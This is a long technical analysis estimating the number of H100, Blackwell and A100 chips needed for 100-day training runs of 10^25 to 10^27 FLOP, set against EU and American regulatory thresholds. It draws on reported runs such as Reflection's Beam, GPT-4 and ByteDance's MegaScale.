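Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute can depend heavily on the method. The list gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP, but the article on GPT-5 supposes that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. A cost of $400 million, at $2 per GPU-hour and Llama's speed per GPU, would imply 2.5×10^26 FLOP. The first estimate is below the American thresholds, while the second is well above them.

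In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its slower scenario gives about 10 for 2027 and 61 for 2030, and its faster one gives about 80 and 528. The projection counts a model and its later retrained versions as one. It assumed compute for the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. The shift to smaller pre-training runs has made that less certain, at least for 2025.

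Little is public about the closed models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. Companies had bought many more chips since its release, so secrecy explains this better than a halt in the growth of training runs. David Sacks's claim that the leading models are near 10^27 FLOP is plausible, but he gave no evidence.

Outsiders do have estimates of whole fleets. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The table gives the number of H100s that a 100-day run needs under the assumptions above.

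| Basis | TFLOP/s per H100 | GPU-hours per 10^25 FLOP | H100s for 10^25 | H100s for 10^26 | H100s for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, 35% of FP8 peak | 693 | 4.0 million | 1,670 | 16,700 | 167,000 |
| Epoch AI's Grok 3 total over 200 million hours | 639 | 4.3 million | 1,810 | 18,100 | 181,000 |
| Llama's measured speed | 342 | 8.1 million | 3,380 | 33,800 | 338,000 |
| Half pre-training, half reinforcement learning | 197 | 14.1 million | 5,870 | 58,700 | 587,000 |

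A run of 10^27 FLOP at Llama's speed would take a fifth of OpenAI's fleet for 100 days, or about a third if half the operations were in reinforcement learning. A tenth of the fleet would give one model 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days with pre-training alone, or 2.9×10^26 with half the operations in reinforcement learning.

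## Blackwell chips and 10^27 FLOP

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. On paper, the fastest versions do BF16 arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast, so a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 132,000 of them instead of 334,000 H100s. Developers have published little about the speeds these chips reach in real training. In the best-documented run, each chip averaged 312 TFLOP/s, an eighth of its BF16 peak and slightly less than Meta and DeepSeek got per chip from the older generation.

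### Peak speeds

Nvidia sells Blackwell in several versions. The B200 goes into eight-chip servers, as the H100 does. The GB200 has a higher power limit, and Nvidia mounts 72 of them in one liquid-cooled rack with Nvidia CPUs. The B300 and GB300 are later versions with more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. The NVIDIA (2026) datasheet lists speeds with sparsity, so the table gives half those values.

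| Chip | BF16 (TFLOP/s) | FP8 (TFLOP/s) | FP4 (TFLOP/s) | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 700 W |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 W |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 W |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,400 W |

The GB300 is faster than the GB200 only in FP4. It runs about 10% slower in eight-chip servers. NVIDIA gives 108 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) in FP4 for such a server, or 13,500 TFLOP/s per chip.

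The choice of performance figure matters more for Blackwell than for the H100. NVIDIA's highest published figure for a rack of 72 GB200s is 1,440 PFLOP/s, which is the FP4 speed with sparsity. The same rack reaches 180 PFLOP/s in BF16 without sparsity. Dividing a legal threshold by the FP4 figure would therefore underestimate the chips needed for a BF16 run by a factor of eight.

### A measured run on 6,144 GB300s

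The AI company Reflection trained a language model called Beam on GB300s and published enough about the run to calculate the speed per chip. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection pre-trained it in BF16 on 23.8 trillion tokens.

1. The training compute is 6 × 23.4×10^9 × 23.8×10^12 = 3.34×10^24 FLOP.
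2. Pre-training lasted 21.9 days, but Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them. The remaining 20.2 days on 6,144 chips are 2.98 million GPU-hours, or 1.07×10^10 chip-seconds.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 312 TFLOP/s per chip.

Reflection's own percentages lead to the same answer. It reports a utilisation of 18%, averaged over all the steps the chips executed, and says that 77% of the time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Multiplying both by the 2,250 TFLOP/s that Reflection uses as the peak gives 312 again. (The GB300's rating in a rack is 2,500, which would lower the 18% to 16%. The throughput stays the same whichever peak one picks.)

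Training Beam took almost exactly as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3×10^24. DeepSeek used 2.66 million H800 hours, so Reflection needed 12% more chip-hours on GB300s, which have 2.5 times the peak speed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GB300, because DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8 and its reported hours may leave out stoppages. Beam also has fewer active parameters than V3, so its chips do less arithmetic for each token they exchange.

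While the job was running normally, utilisation was 21%, or about 470 TFLOP/s per chip, nearly 1.4 times the speed of V3's chips by the same formula. Interruptions and the slow restarts after them brought the run's overall speed per chip slightly below V3's. The job recovered from a stoppage 103 times in 20.2 days, about once every 4.7 hours. That is one stoppage per 29,000 chip-hours, compared with one failure per 50,000 chip-hours in Meta's Llama run.

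A typical recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the fault, clearing the old job and finding chips, and 4.2 minutes starting the software. At that pace the 103 recoveries would take only 17 hours, but the run went about 110 hours without useful progress. Most of that time must have gone into a few much longer outages and repeating work done since the last saved copy.

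The 77% also doesn't account for the slow recovery after each restart. The job typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before reaching that level.

Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with new alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and better detection of bad hardware. The share of useful time rose from 73% to 92%. With that share and 21% utilisation, a GB300 would average about 436 TFLOP/s, which is probably a better guide to what an experienced team can get from such a model.

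Reflection used 6,144 chips for the job, but the 96 racks held 6,912. It kept eight of the 72 chips in each rack as spares, which ran less important work.

### Reinforcement learning took more chip-hours than pre-training

Reflection then ran about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 GB300s, which took about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice the total for pre-training. Between 80 and 84% of the chips generated answers, and the rest used those answers to update the model.

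Reflection does not give the number of operations for this phase. For Beam to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have needed to average about 260 TFLOP/s, close to the pre-training speed. Chips usually run far slower than that when generating text, so Beam is probably below the threshold even though its developer used some 10 million GB300-hours. At the 35% of BF16 peak assumed in the worked example, the same number of hours would yield 3×10^25 FLOP.

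### Why the gain is smaller than the peak suggests

In its datasheet, NVIDIA projects that, on 32,768 chips, a large mixture-of-experts model would train three times as fast on B200s as on H100s, and four times as fast on GB200 racks. Both projected speedups exceed the rise in peak speed, so Blackwell would have to run at a higher utilisation than the H100 to achieve them.

Real training runs usually fall short even of measured benchmarks. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests of Llama 3 405B on 576 to 2,304 H100s, run with Nvidia's scripts on Nvidia's own cluster. Utilisation was about 54% in BF16, or 534 TFLOP/s per chip. Meta's chips averaged 342 TFLOP/s, about a third less, over the whole training of nearly the same model. Some of the gap comes from scale and some from the benchmark's newer software, but developers should expect a similar drop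 from any Blackwell benchmark.

Each H100 in those tests had a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, as did each of Reflection's GB300s. The GB300 does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast, but its link between racks is no faster, so it spends a larger share of each step waiting unless the developer finds a way to send less data. Reflection also found that a routine for normalising numbers occupied processor blocks that the network transfers needed, and replacing it made each step 10% shorter.

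A GB200 reads 8 terabytes a second from its memory, or 4 trillion 16-bit numbers. To sustain its peak BF16 speed, it has to perform 625 operations with every number it reads. In FP8 it can read twice as many numbers and perform twice as many operations per second, so the ratio is unchanged, but converting between formats uses up part of the gain, as it probably did in DeepSeek's run.

In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper connections inside the rack remained unreliable even after long testing, and operators complained about poor tools for finding the faults. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble with 2,048 new B300s, used to train a model with 13 billion active parameters. The chips failed intermittently until firmware updates reduced the problem,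 and some versions of the standard training software ran slower than others on the new hardware. The team also switched from FP8 back to BF16, one of six changes made at the same time to stop the training from collapsing. They had no time to test which of the six helped, so this is only weak evidence that FP8 was at fault.

These problems shrink as a chip generation ages. Patel and Nishball report that between January and December 2024, software updates alone raised BF16 utilisation for a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s from 34% to 54%. If a model like Beam sped up by the same 57%, its GB300s would run at about 740 TFLOP/s between stoppages. The worked examples use 35% of BF16 peak, or 875 TFLOP/s, which is therefore plausible for a mature Blackwell cluster, but no published run has reached it.

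### What a rack of 72 chips changes

A GB200 or GB300 rack connects 72 chips with fast links, compared with eight in an H100 server, and each chip's connection is twice as fast. In Reflection's racks, a chip can send about 900 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its rack and 50 to chips in other racks.

This helps most with mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, which would all fit in a single rack, so tokens would not have to cross the slower network between servers. Reflection arranged Beam's pre-training this way, keeping communication between experts and within the attention step on the fast links. It used 64 chips per rack, a convenient power of two.

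The rack also has much more memory connected by fast links. Training needs 12 bytes per parameter, so the 640 gigabytes in a server of eight H100s can hold a model of about 53 billion parameters, and the 13.4 terabytes in a GB200 rack can hold one of about 1.1 trillion. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta spread over 128 H100s, would fit in one rack, and data would move between blocks of layers without using the slow network.

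There is a limit to how finely a developer can divide each layer of a dense model. Patel and Nishball explain that GPT-3 runs better on H100s when four chips share a layer than when eight do, because with eight, each chip's slice of the model is only 1,536 numbers wide instead of 3,072. To keep slices of 3,072 across 64 chips, a model would have to be 16 times as wide as GPT-3. Developers of dense models would probably divide the rack into smaller groups of chips, with each group computing some of the layers and passing its results to the next.

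A failure in a large rack also disables more chips at once. During Beam's reinforcement learning, one fault took down several racks, and Reflection lost about 7% of the data in that batch.

Nvidia projects that GB200 racks are 1.33 times as fast as B200 servers with the same number of chips. The GB200's higher peak performance accounts for a factor of 1.11, and the rack accounts for the remaining speedup of roughly 20%.

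### Training in 4-bit numbers

Blackwell chips are the first from Nvidia that can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers. These numbers can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or their negatives. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, makes up for this by giving each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scaling factor and each matrix a 32-bit one.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.9. The software divides the whole block by 0.15, so that 0.9 becomes 6, the largest value available. A weight of 0.2 becomes 1.33, which rounds to 1.5 and turns back into 0.225 after the multiplication. A weight of 0.03 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Errors of this size would ruin the training of a large model if nothing else changed. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper by Nvidia, combines four remedies:

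- About 15% of the network stays in BF16, mostly the last layers. In Nvidia's tests training diverged when every layer was in FP4.
- Before one of the two multiplications in the backward pass, the software mixes neighbouring numbers with a random but reversible transformation. An extreme value is then spread over the block instead of pushing the other 15 numbers towards zero.
- Weights share a scaling factor in squares of 16 by 16, so the forward and backward passes use identical rounded weights although they read them in different directions.
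- The corrections to the weights are rounded up or down at random. A value of 1.2 becomes 1.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in the rest, so the errors cancel out on average.

With these fixes, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in 4-bit NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's error was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and about 1.5% higher at the end. It scored 62.58% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model. It did slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding, which Nvidia thinks may be noise.

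Nvidia has since used the method on much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) covers a mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion active parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8×10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers a model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active according to Reflection's comparison of models. Nvidia calls it the largest stable and accurate NVFP4 run so far. By Nvidia's last reported check, at 16 trillion tokens, the run had used at least 5.3×10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold.

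Nvidia took saved copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued training each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the errors. The gap was below 0.4% on average, so switching to BF16 at those points would have gained little. Nvidia didn't train a second copy in BF16 from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how good that model would have been.

More careful comparisons exist for smaller models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a trillion tokens each in both formats. With an improved recipe, the 4-bit versions had final errors up to 1.2% higher for a dense model of 8 billion parameters and 0.81% higher for a mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion. When they put every layer of the 8-billion model into NVFP4, training went well at first but diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes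 also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens. A short test of 4-bit training is therefore weak evidence about a long one, and nobody has published results for a run above 10^25 FLOP. Employees of Nvidia, which sells the chips, took part in all of this research. Reflection and Arcee, the company behind the Trinity model, both ended up pre-training on Blackwell in BF16.

The GB200's matrix units work four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and the GB300's work six times as fast. With 15% of the arithmetic still in BF16, training could speed up by at most 2.8 times on a GB200 and 3.4 times on a GB300, and only if the chips did nothing but arithmetic. If arithmetic takes up 35% of each step and everything else takes as long as before, the whole step speeds up by only about 1.3 times on either chip. The actual speedup is probably in between, since 4-bit numbers also reduce memory traffic.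 For FP8, the H100 benchmarks for Llama 3 405B imply a speedup of 1.6 times over BF16, compared with two times on the datasheet.

The EU and the American states count operations the same way whatever their number format, so a developer who trains with fewer than 16 bits per number could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with as few as 4,800 GB200s instead of 13,200. This seems to me a fair result for a rule about capabilities, since the models are almost as good as those trained in 16 bits. But it makes the rule harder to enforce by counting chips, because a software change can let the same cluster perform up to 2.8 times as many operations. A rule that weighted operations by their number of bits, as American export controls do for chip speed, would count 10^26 FLOP of such training as 3.6×10^25 16-bit operations.

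### 10^27 FLOP in 100 days

A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs 1.16×10^20 useful operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the chips must have a combined peak of 3.3×10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing this by each chip's peak gives the chip counts in the table.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 334,000 | 167,000 | – |
| B200 | 147,000 | 73,500 | 36,700 |
| GB200 | 132,000 | 66,100 | 33,100 |
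| GB300 | 132,000 | 66,100 | 22,000 |

The BF16 column is a reasonable target for a skilled developer. The FP8 and FP4 columns assume that utilisation stays at 35% when peak performance doubles or quadruples, which doesn't match the measurements. With the speedups estimated above, a developer would need about 83,000 GB200s in FP8 and between 48,000 and 103,000 in FP4.

Patel and Nishball estimate that a large cloud company pays about $3.9 million for a GB200 rack and $250,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, including network and storage. The 132,000 GB200s would fill 1,840 racks and cost about $7.2 billion, compared with $10.4 billion for 334,000 H100s. Over its lifetime, a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it pays off only if it is at least 1.6 times as fast. Meta's H100s achieved 342 TFLOP/s, so a GB200 would have to reach 547 TFLOP/s. Beam's chips did not reach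 that even between stoppages, although a GB300 in FP8 probably would.

Blackwell chips use less power than H100s for the same training compute. NVIDIA's eight-chip B200 server draws up to 14.3 kW, or about 1.8 kW per chip. With cooling, the 147,000 B200s needed in BF16 would draw about 300 MW, as much as a large industrial site, compared with roughly 500 MW for the equivalent H100s.

Failures would be a bigger problem for a run of this size than any of these costs. A cluster of 132,000 chips would have a fault every 13 minutes at the rate Reflection recorded, or every 23 minutes at the rate of Meta's Llama run. Restarting the whole job takes nearly ten minutes, so a developer would have to repair parts of the cluster while the rest keeps training, as Meta did in its test on 98,000 H100s. If it also kept one chip in nine as a spare, as Reflection did, it would have to install about 149,000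 chips.

The next table gives chip counts for 100-day runs at the speeds discussed so far.

| Basis | TFLOP/s per chip | Chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 | Chips for 10^26 | Chips for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, whole pre-training run (GB300, BF16) | 312 | 8.9 million | 3,710 | 37,100 | 371,000 |
| Beam, after the fixes (GB300, BF16) | 436 | 6.4 million | 2,650 | 26,500 | 265,000 |
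| GB200 at 35% of BF16 peak | 875 | 3.2 million | 1,320 | 13,200 | 132,000 |
| GB200 in FP8, 1.6 times as fast | 1,400 | 2.0 million | 830 | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| GB200 in FP4, 2.8 times as fast | 2,410 | 1.2 million | 480 | 4,800 | 48,000 |

The first two rows are based on a run, and the other three on assumptions. I expect a large BF16 run today to need roughly 130,000 to 265,000 chips to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is the range between the second and third rows.

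### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is xAI's second large cluster in Memphis. In July 2025 Musk announced that it would have about 550,000 GB200s and GB300s. The durations here are for the cluster as planned, because his figure is not a count of installed chips.

At 35% of BF16 peak, 550,000 chips perform 4.8×10^20 FLOP/s. They would reach 10^27 FLOP in 24 days, 10^26 in two and a half days and 10^25 in under six hours. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take 48 days at the speed of Beam's chips after the fixes, and 67 days at their average speed over the whole run. If only 200,000 of the chips were in service, it would take 66 days at 35% of peak.

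A single training run is unlikely to use the whole site for now. Some part of it would break every three minutes at Reflection's failure rate, and more often than every six minutes even at Meta's. A company with this many chips also needs them for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users. A quarter of the planned cluster could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days at 35% utilisation, leaving the rest free for other work.

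### Vera Rubin

Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell is Vera Rubin. No developer has published a training run on it, so any estimate of how many chips it would take rests on assumptions. If a Rubin chip improved on the GB200 by as much as the GB200 improved on the H100, about 2.5 times in BF16, it would achieve about 2,200 TFLOP/s at 35% utilisation. At that rate, 52,000 chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and 5,200 could perform 10^26.

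The step from the GB200 to the GB300 suggests a different pattern, since Nvidia raised the FP4 speed but not the BF16 or FP8 speed. If Rubin's gains are also mostly in FP4, the number of chips needed for a BF16 run will fall much less, and developers who can train large models in 4 bits will benefit most.

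## GPT-4 and the A100: could an A100 fleet reach 10^26 FLOP?

Older chips count towards a FLOP threshold just as new ones do. The A100 has only about a third of the H100's peak speed in BF16, but by 2023 it was the most common chip in the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues catalogued. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, reportedly on about 25,000 A100s for a little over three months. That run took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's 10^25 threshold and a fifth of the American states' 10^26 threshold. At the same speed per chip, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 109,000 A100s, over four times as many as in the largest A100 cluster on record.

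### How the GPT-4 figures became public

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute or the hardware it used. Most of what outsiders know comes from the newsletter SemiAnalysis. Its July 2023 article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) described how OpenAI built and trained the model, based on "many sources", all unnamed. Only paying subscribers could read the training figures, but copies circulated almost immediately. One copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives about 2.15×10^25 FLOP on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36% utilisation. The investment platform Longport (2023) relayed the same numbers a day after the article appeared.

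Repetition has made these figures look better supported than they are. A month later, the programmer George Hotz's *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023) gave the same number of chips and 90 days of training but a total of 3×10^25 FLOP, which would need about 49% utilisation. When Patel and Nishball returned to GPT-4 in the same newsletter in 2024, they kept the newsletter's earlier total and training time but put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s, which raises the utilisation to between 40 and 44%.

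Epoch AI's list *Compute-intensive models* gives a "rough estimate" of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90% interval from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25. The low end would put GPT-4 just under the EU's threshold. The entry is also labelled "Speculative", which in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* means that the true value could be up to 30 times larger or smaller. The interval is a much better guide here, since the reported chips would fall far short of a total 30 times larger even if they ran at peak performance throughout.

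### 106 TFLOP/s per chip

The middle of each reported range gives the following:

1. 25,000 chips running for 95 days make 2.05×10^11 chip-seconds, or 57 million A100-hours.
2. At the A100's BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s, they could perform 6.4×10^25 FLOP in that time.
3. At 34% utilisation they perform 2.18×10^25 FLOP, which is 106 TFLOP/s per chip.

The result is close to the reported total, but this is weak confirmation. If one divides 2.15×10^25 by what the cluster could do at peak, the answer is 32% for a run of 100 days and 35% for one of 90, almost exactly the reported range. So the utilisation was probably calculated from the total rather than measured. (The price in the reposts doesn't quite fit either. They give $63 million at $1 per A100-hour, which is 105 days on 25,000 chips.)

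The total of 2.15×10^25 FLOP may come from a count of the model's operations. Epoch AI cites online reports, also unconfirmed by OpenAI, that GPT-4 processed 13 trillion tokens in training. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that total would imply about 276 billion active parameters. This is about 15% of the roughly 1.8 trillion parameters AIwire (2024) gives for GPT-4, which is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model.

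If the chips and dates are right, they also narrow Epoch AI's interval. The top of the interval, 4.4×10^25 FLOP, would require 214 TFLOP/s per chip, or 69% of peak, well above anything published for thousands of A100s. The bottom would require only 13% of peak, which is low but possible for a run with many stoppages. According to the reposts, GPT-4's low utilisation was partly due to "an absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies.

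### ByteDance's 55%

ByteDance got considerably more out of the same chips. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, describe its training software and test it on a conventional model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. On 12,288 GPUs the software reached 55.2% utilisation, or 172 TFLOP/s per chip. The paper names only the A100's generation, Ampere, but its percentages match a peak of 312 TFLOP/s. (It gives the cluster's total speed as 2,166 PFLOP/s, which would be 176 per chip. This is probably a typing error for 2,116, since that number fits both the percentage and the measured tokens per second.)

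Megatron-LM, the open-source Nvidia software that ByteDance started from, reached 41.2% utilisation on the same 12,288 chips. In a test on 256 chips, Jiang and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, and utilisation rose 17.6 points, from 47.7% to 65.3%. Letting chips exchange data while they compute added 6.2 points. Changing the model to run two parts of each layer at once and compare each token only with a limited window of earlier ones added 5.6, so a developer who kept a standard model design would lose nearly a third of the gain. A larger batch size added 3.0 points, and faster basic operations and better data loading added most of the rest.

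More than half of peak is not unusual for A100s in a test, though. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, reported 502 PFLOP/s on 3,072 GPUs for a trillion-parameter model. That is 52% of peak, or 163 TFLOP/s per GPU.

A utilisation of 55% is too optimistic for planning a run of 10^26 FLOP. It leaves out the time lost to failures. ByteDance reports over 90% useful time for a real run on more than 10,000 GPUs, and a 10% loss would lower the average to 155 TFLOP/s per chip. Utilisation also fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the cluster grew from 3,072 to 12,288 chips with the same batch, and a cluster for 10^26 FLOP would be several times larger. GPT-4 also reportedly used a mixture of experts, which requires coordination between chips that the dense test model didn't need.

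The table gives the number of A100s for 10^26 FLOP at each speed.

| Basis | TFLOP/s per A100 | 100 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 25,000 chips | 106 | 109,000 | 60,600 | 29,900 |
| GPT-4, if OpenAI used 20,000 chips | 131 | 88,400 | 49,100 | 24,200 |
| MegaScale, with 10% of time lost | 155 | 74,700 | 41,500 | 20,500 |
| MegaScale, while running | 172 | 67,200 | 37,300 | 18,400 |

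### The largest A100 clusters

GPT-4's 25,000 chips appear to be the largest publicly described A100 cluster. ByteDance wrote that its largest cluster for language models had more than 10,000 Ampere GPUs in September 2023, and that it was already building its next clusters with GPUs of the H100's generation. Of the 16 largest models in *Compute-intensive models* in early 2025, GPT-4 is the only one listed with A100s, but nine of the others have no hardware listed.

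Developers never built a 100,000-chip A100 cluster because the H100 arrived before they needed it. Google may have come closest with its own chips of the same period. Epoch AI guesses that Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 57,000 TPU v4 chips with about 5×10^25 FLOP. If these speculative numbers are roughly right, Google has already run a fleet about as large as the one in the 180-day column and got halfway to 10^26 FLOP.

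### Network, memory and power

The network would be less of a problem than the number of chips suggests. Each A100 in ByteDance's cluster has a 200-gigabit-per-second connection to other servers, half of what an H100 usually gets, but an A100 does less than a third of an H100's arithmetic. Relative to its speed, it can exchange about 1.6 times as much data as an H100, which may partly explain why ByteDance's utilisation was higher than Meta's with Llama. ByteDance connects its chips through three layers of 64-port switches at full bandwidth. On paper, this design can connect 131,072 chips at 200 gigabits each, enough for the 109,000. At 400 gigabits the limit is 65,536, so an H100 cluster would need a fourth layer at a smaller size.

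Housing the chips would be harder. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, the A100 machine that trained the model behind ChatGPT took up a whole Microsoft data centre. If that machine was about as large as GPT-4's, 109,000 A100s would fill four or five such buildings, and some of the training traffic would have to travel between them.

Nvidia sold the A100 with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and Epoch AI lists the smaller version for GPT-4. Patel and Nishball put the weights and running averages of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at up to 10.8 terabytes, which alone would fill 270 of the smaller chips or 135 of the larger ones. According to the reposts, OpenAI split each layer over 8 chips and the layers over a sequence of 15 such groups. Those 120 chips hold only 4.8 terabytes at 40 gigabytes each, so OpenAI must have spread part of the data over several copies of the model,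 an assumption also found in the reposts.

Chips in a line of 15 groups also spend part of each step idle. By the formula in Meta's Llama paper, with one block of layers per group, a developer has to send 140 small batches down the line in each step to keep the idle share at 10%. A 10^26 run would be much easier on the 80-gigabyte A100, which has as much memory as an H100 and would allow a shorter line.

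Power costs more per operation on A100s, but the total is manageable. The 109,000 chips would need about 90 MW, compared with 49 MW for H100s doing the same run at Llama's speed. Over 100 days, the extra power would cost about $8 million at the $0.078 per kilowatt-hour that Patel and Nishball use.

A company that fills 90 MW with A100s gives up much more than that, because data-centre power is scarce and newer chips earn more with it. *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports Nvidia's claim that a megawatt of GB200 racks produces 9.2 million tokens a second when serving a model, compared with 2 million for the H100's generation, Hopper. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". He was selling Blackwell, but the argument applies even more strongly to A100s.

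### Failures and old chips

ByteDance's production run restarted over 100 times in several weeks. If it lasted three weeks on 10,000 chips, it restarted once every five hours, or once per 50,000 chip-hours, which is the failure rate of Meta's Llama run. If it lasted longer, the failure rate was lower. Finding and diagnosing a fault took under 10 minutes on average, and catching up with the lost work took up to 15 more. Losing 25 minutes every five hours wastes about 8% of the time, which fits the reported useful time of over 90%.

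The same 25-minute recovery would make a run on 100,000 chips impractical. At this failure rate, 67,200 A100s would have a failure every 45 minutes and spend more than half their time recovering. Past 60,000 chips, adding more would slow the run, because the extra stoppages would lose more computation than the extra chips contribute. The fastest possible run to 10^26 FLOP would take about 224 days, or about 150 if failures come at random and some occur during a recovery. ByteDance's 2023 methods therefore could not achieve the 100-day runs in the table, and a developer would need something like the partial restarts that Meta has since tested on H100s.

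Age could make this worse. A100s came out in 2020, and the oldest have had six years of use. There seems to be no public measurement of how failure rates change over that time. Slow machines are a related problem. ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines ran noticeably slower than the rest, some by about 10%, and held back the whole job until engineers removed them. At that rate, a fleet of 109,000 chips would have about 70 slow servers. However, an old fleet has had its early faults repaired and runs on mature software, advantages that new Blackwell clusters lacked.

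### No FP8

A100 owners cannot halve their chip count by switching to 8-bit training, which widens the gap to newer chips, though by how much is less clear. At the H100's launch, NVIDIA claimed it had nine times the A100's training performance at scale, but the company's later figures imply much less. At NVIDIA's 2024 conference, Huang said that 8,000 Hopper chips could train a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in 90 days (Smith and Bonshor, 2024, *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog*). That comes to 17 million chip-hours, compared with 57 million A100-hours for GPT-4. If the two runs are alike, an H100 replaces about 3.3 A100s, only slightly more than the ratio of their peak BF16 speeds.

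The H100 did slightly better in a real training run. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B with 1.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4, on up to 6,144 H100s at 41 to 42% utilisation. Each H100 therefore did the work of about 3.9 of GPT-4's A100s, or about 2.4 A100s running at MegaScale's speed.

### Strained, or only expensive?

An A100 fleet can clearly reach 10^25 FLOP. A 100-day run at that scale takes 7,500 to 10,900 A100s, fewer than ByteDance had in 2023 and less than half the number OpenAI reportedly used in 2022.

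One argument that 10^26 FLOP would strain an A100 fleet is that a 100-day run would need three to more than four times as many chips as the largest known cluster, several buildings to house them, and a way of surviving failures that nobody has shown on A100s. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) also estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, so a developer with only A100s would need chips for experiments as well.

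Enough money or time could arguably overcome these obstacles. Renting the A100s at $1 an hour would cost between $180 million and $260 million, compared with about $160 million for H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at Llama's speed. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million, or $32,000 per chip including servers and network, and assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year. At that rate, six-year-old A100s are worth about a seventh of their original price, and 109,000 of them would cost about $500 million. Enough four-year-old H100s for the same run would cost about $290 million. These are rough estimates, since second-hand prices may not follow a formula, but buying A100s looks affordable, though a worse deal than buying H100s.

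Suppose a developer has GPT-4's 25,000 A100s and ByteDance's software, and loses 25 minutes to a failure every two hours. Each chip would still average about 136 TFLOP/s, and the fleet would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 340 days, compared with 436 days at GPT-4's own speed. This suggests that time is the main obstacle, and that the run is feasible if the developer can wait most of a year. Finishing in 100 days would be difficult, and perhaps impractical.

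A company with access to current hardware has no reason to use A100s for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Training on A100s matters to developers who cannot buy newer chips and to inspectors deciding which old clusters to watch.

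| Basis | TFLOP/s per chip | Chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 in 100 days | Chips for 10^26 in 100 days | Chips for 10^27 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 25,000 chips | 106 | 26.2 million | 10,900 | 109,000 | 1.09 million |
| MegaScale, with 10% of time lost | 155 | 17.9 million | 7,470 | 74,700 | 747,000 |
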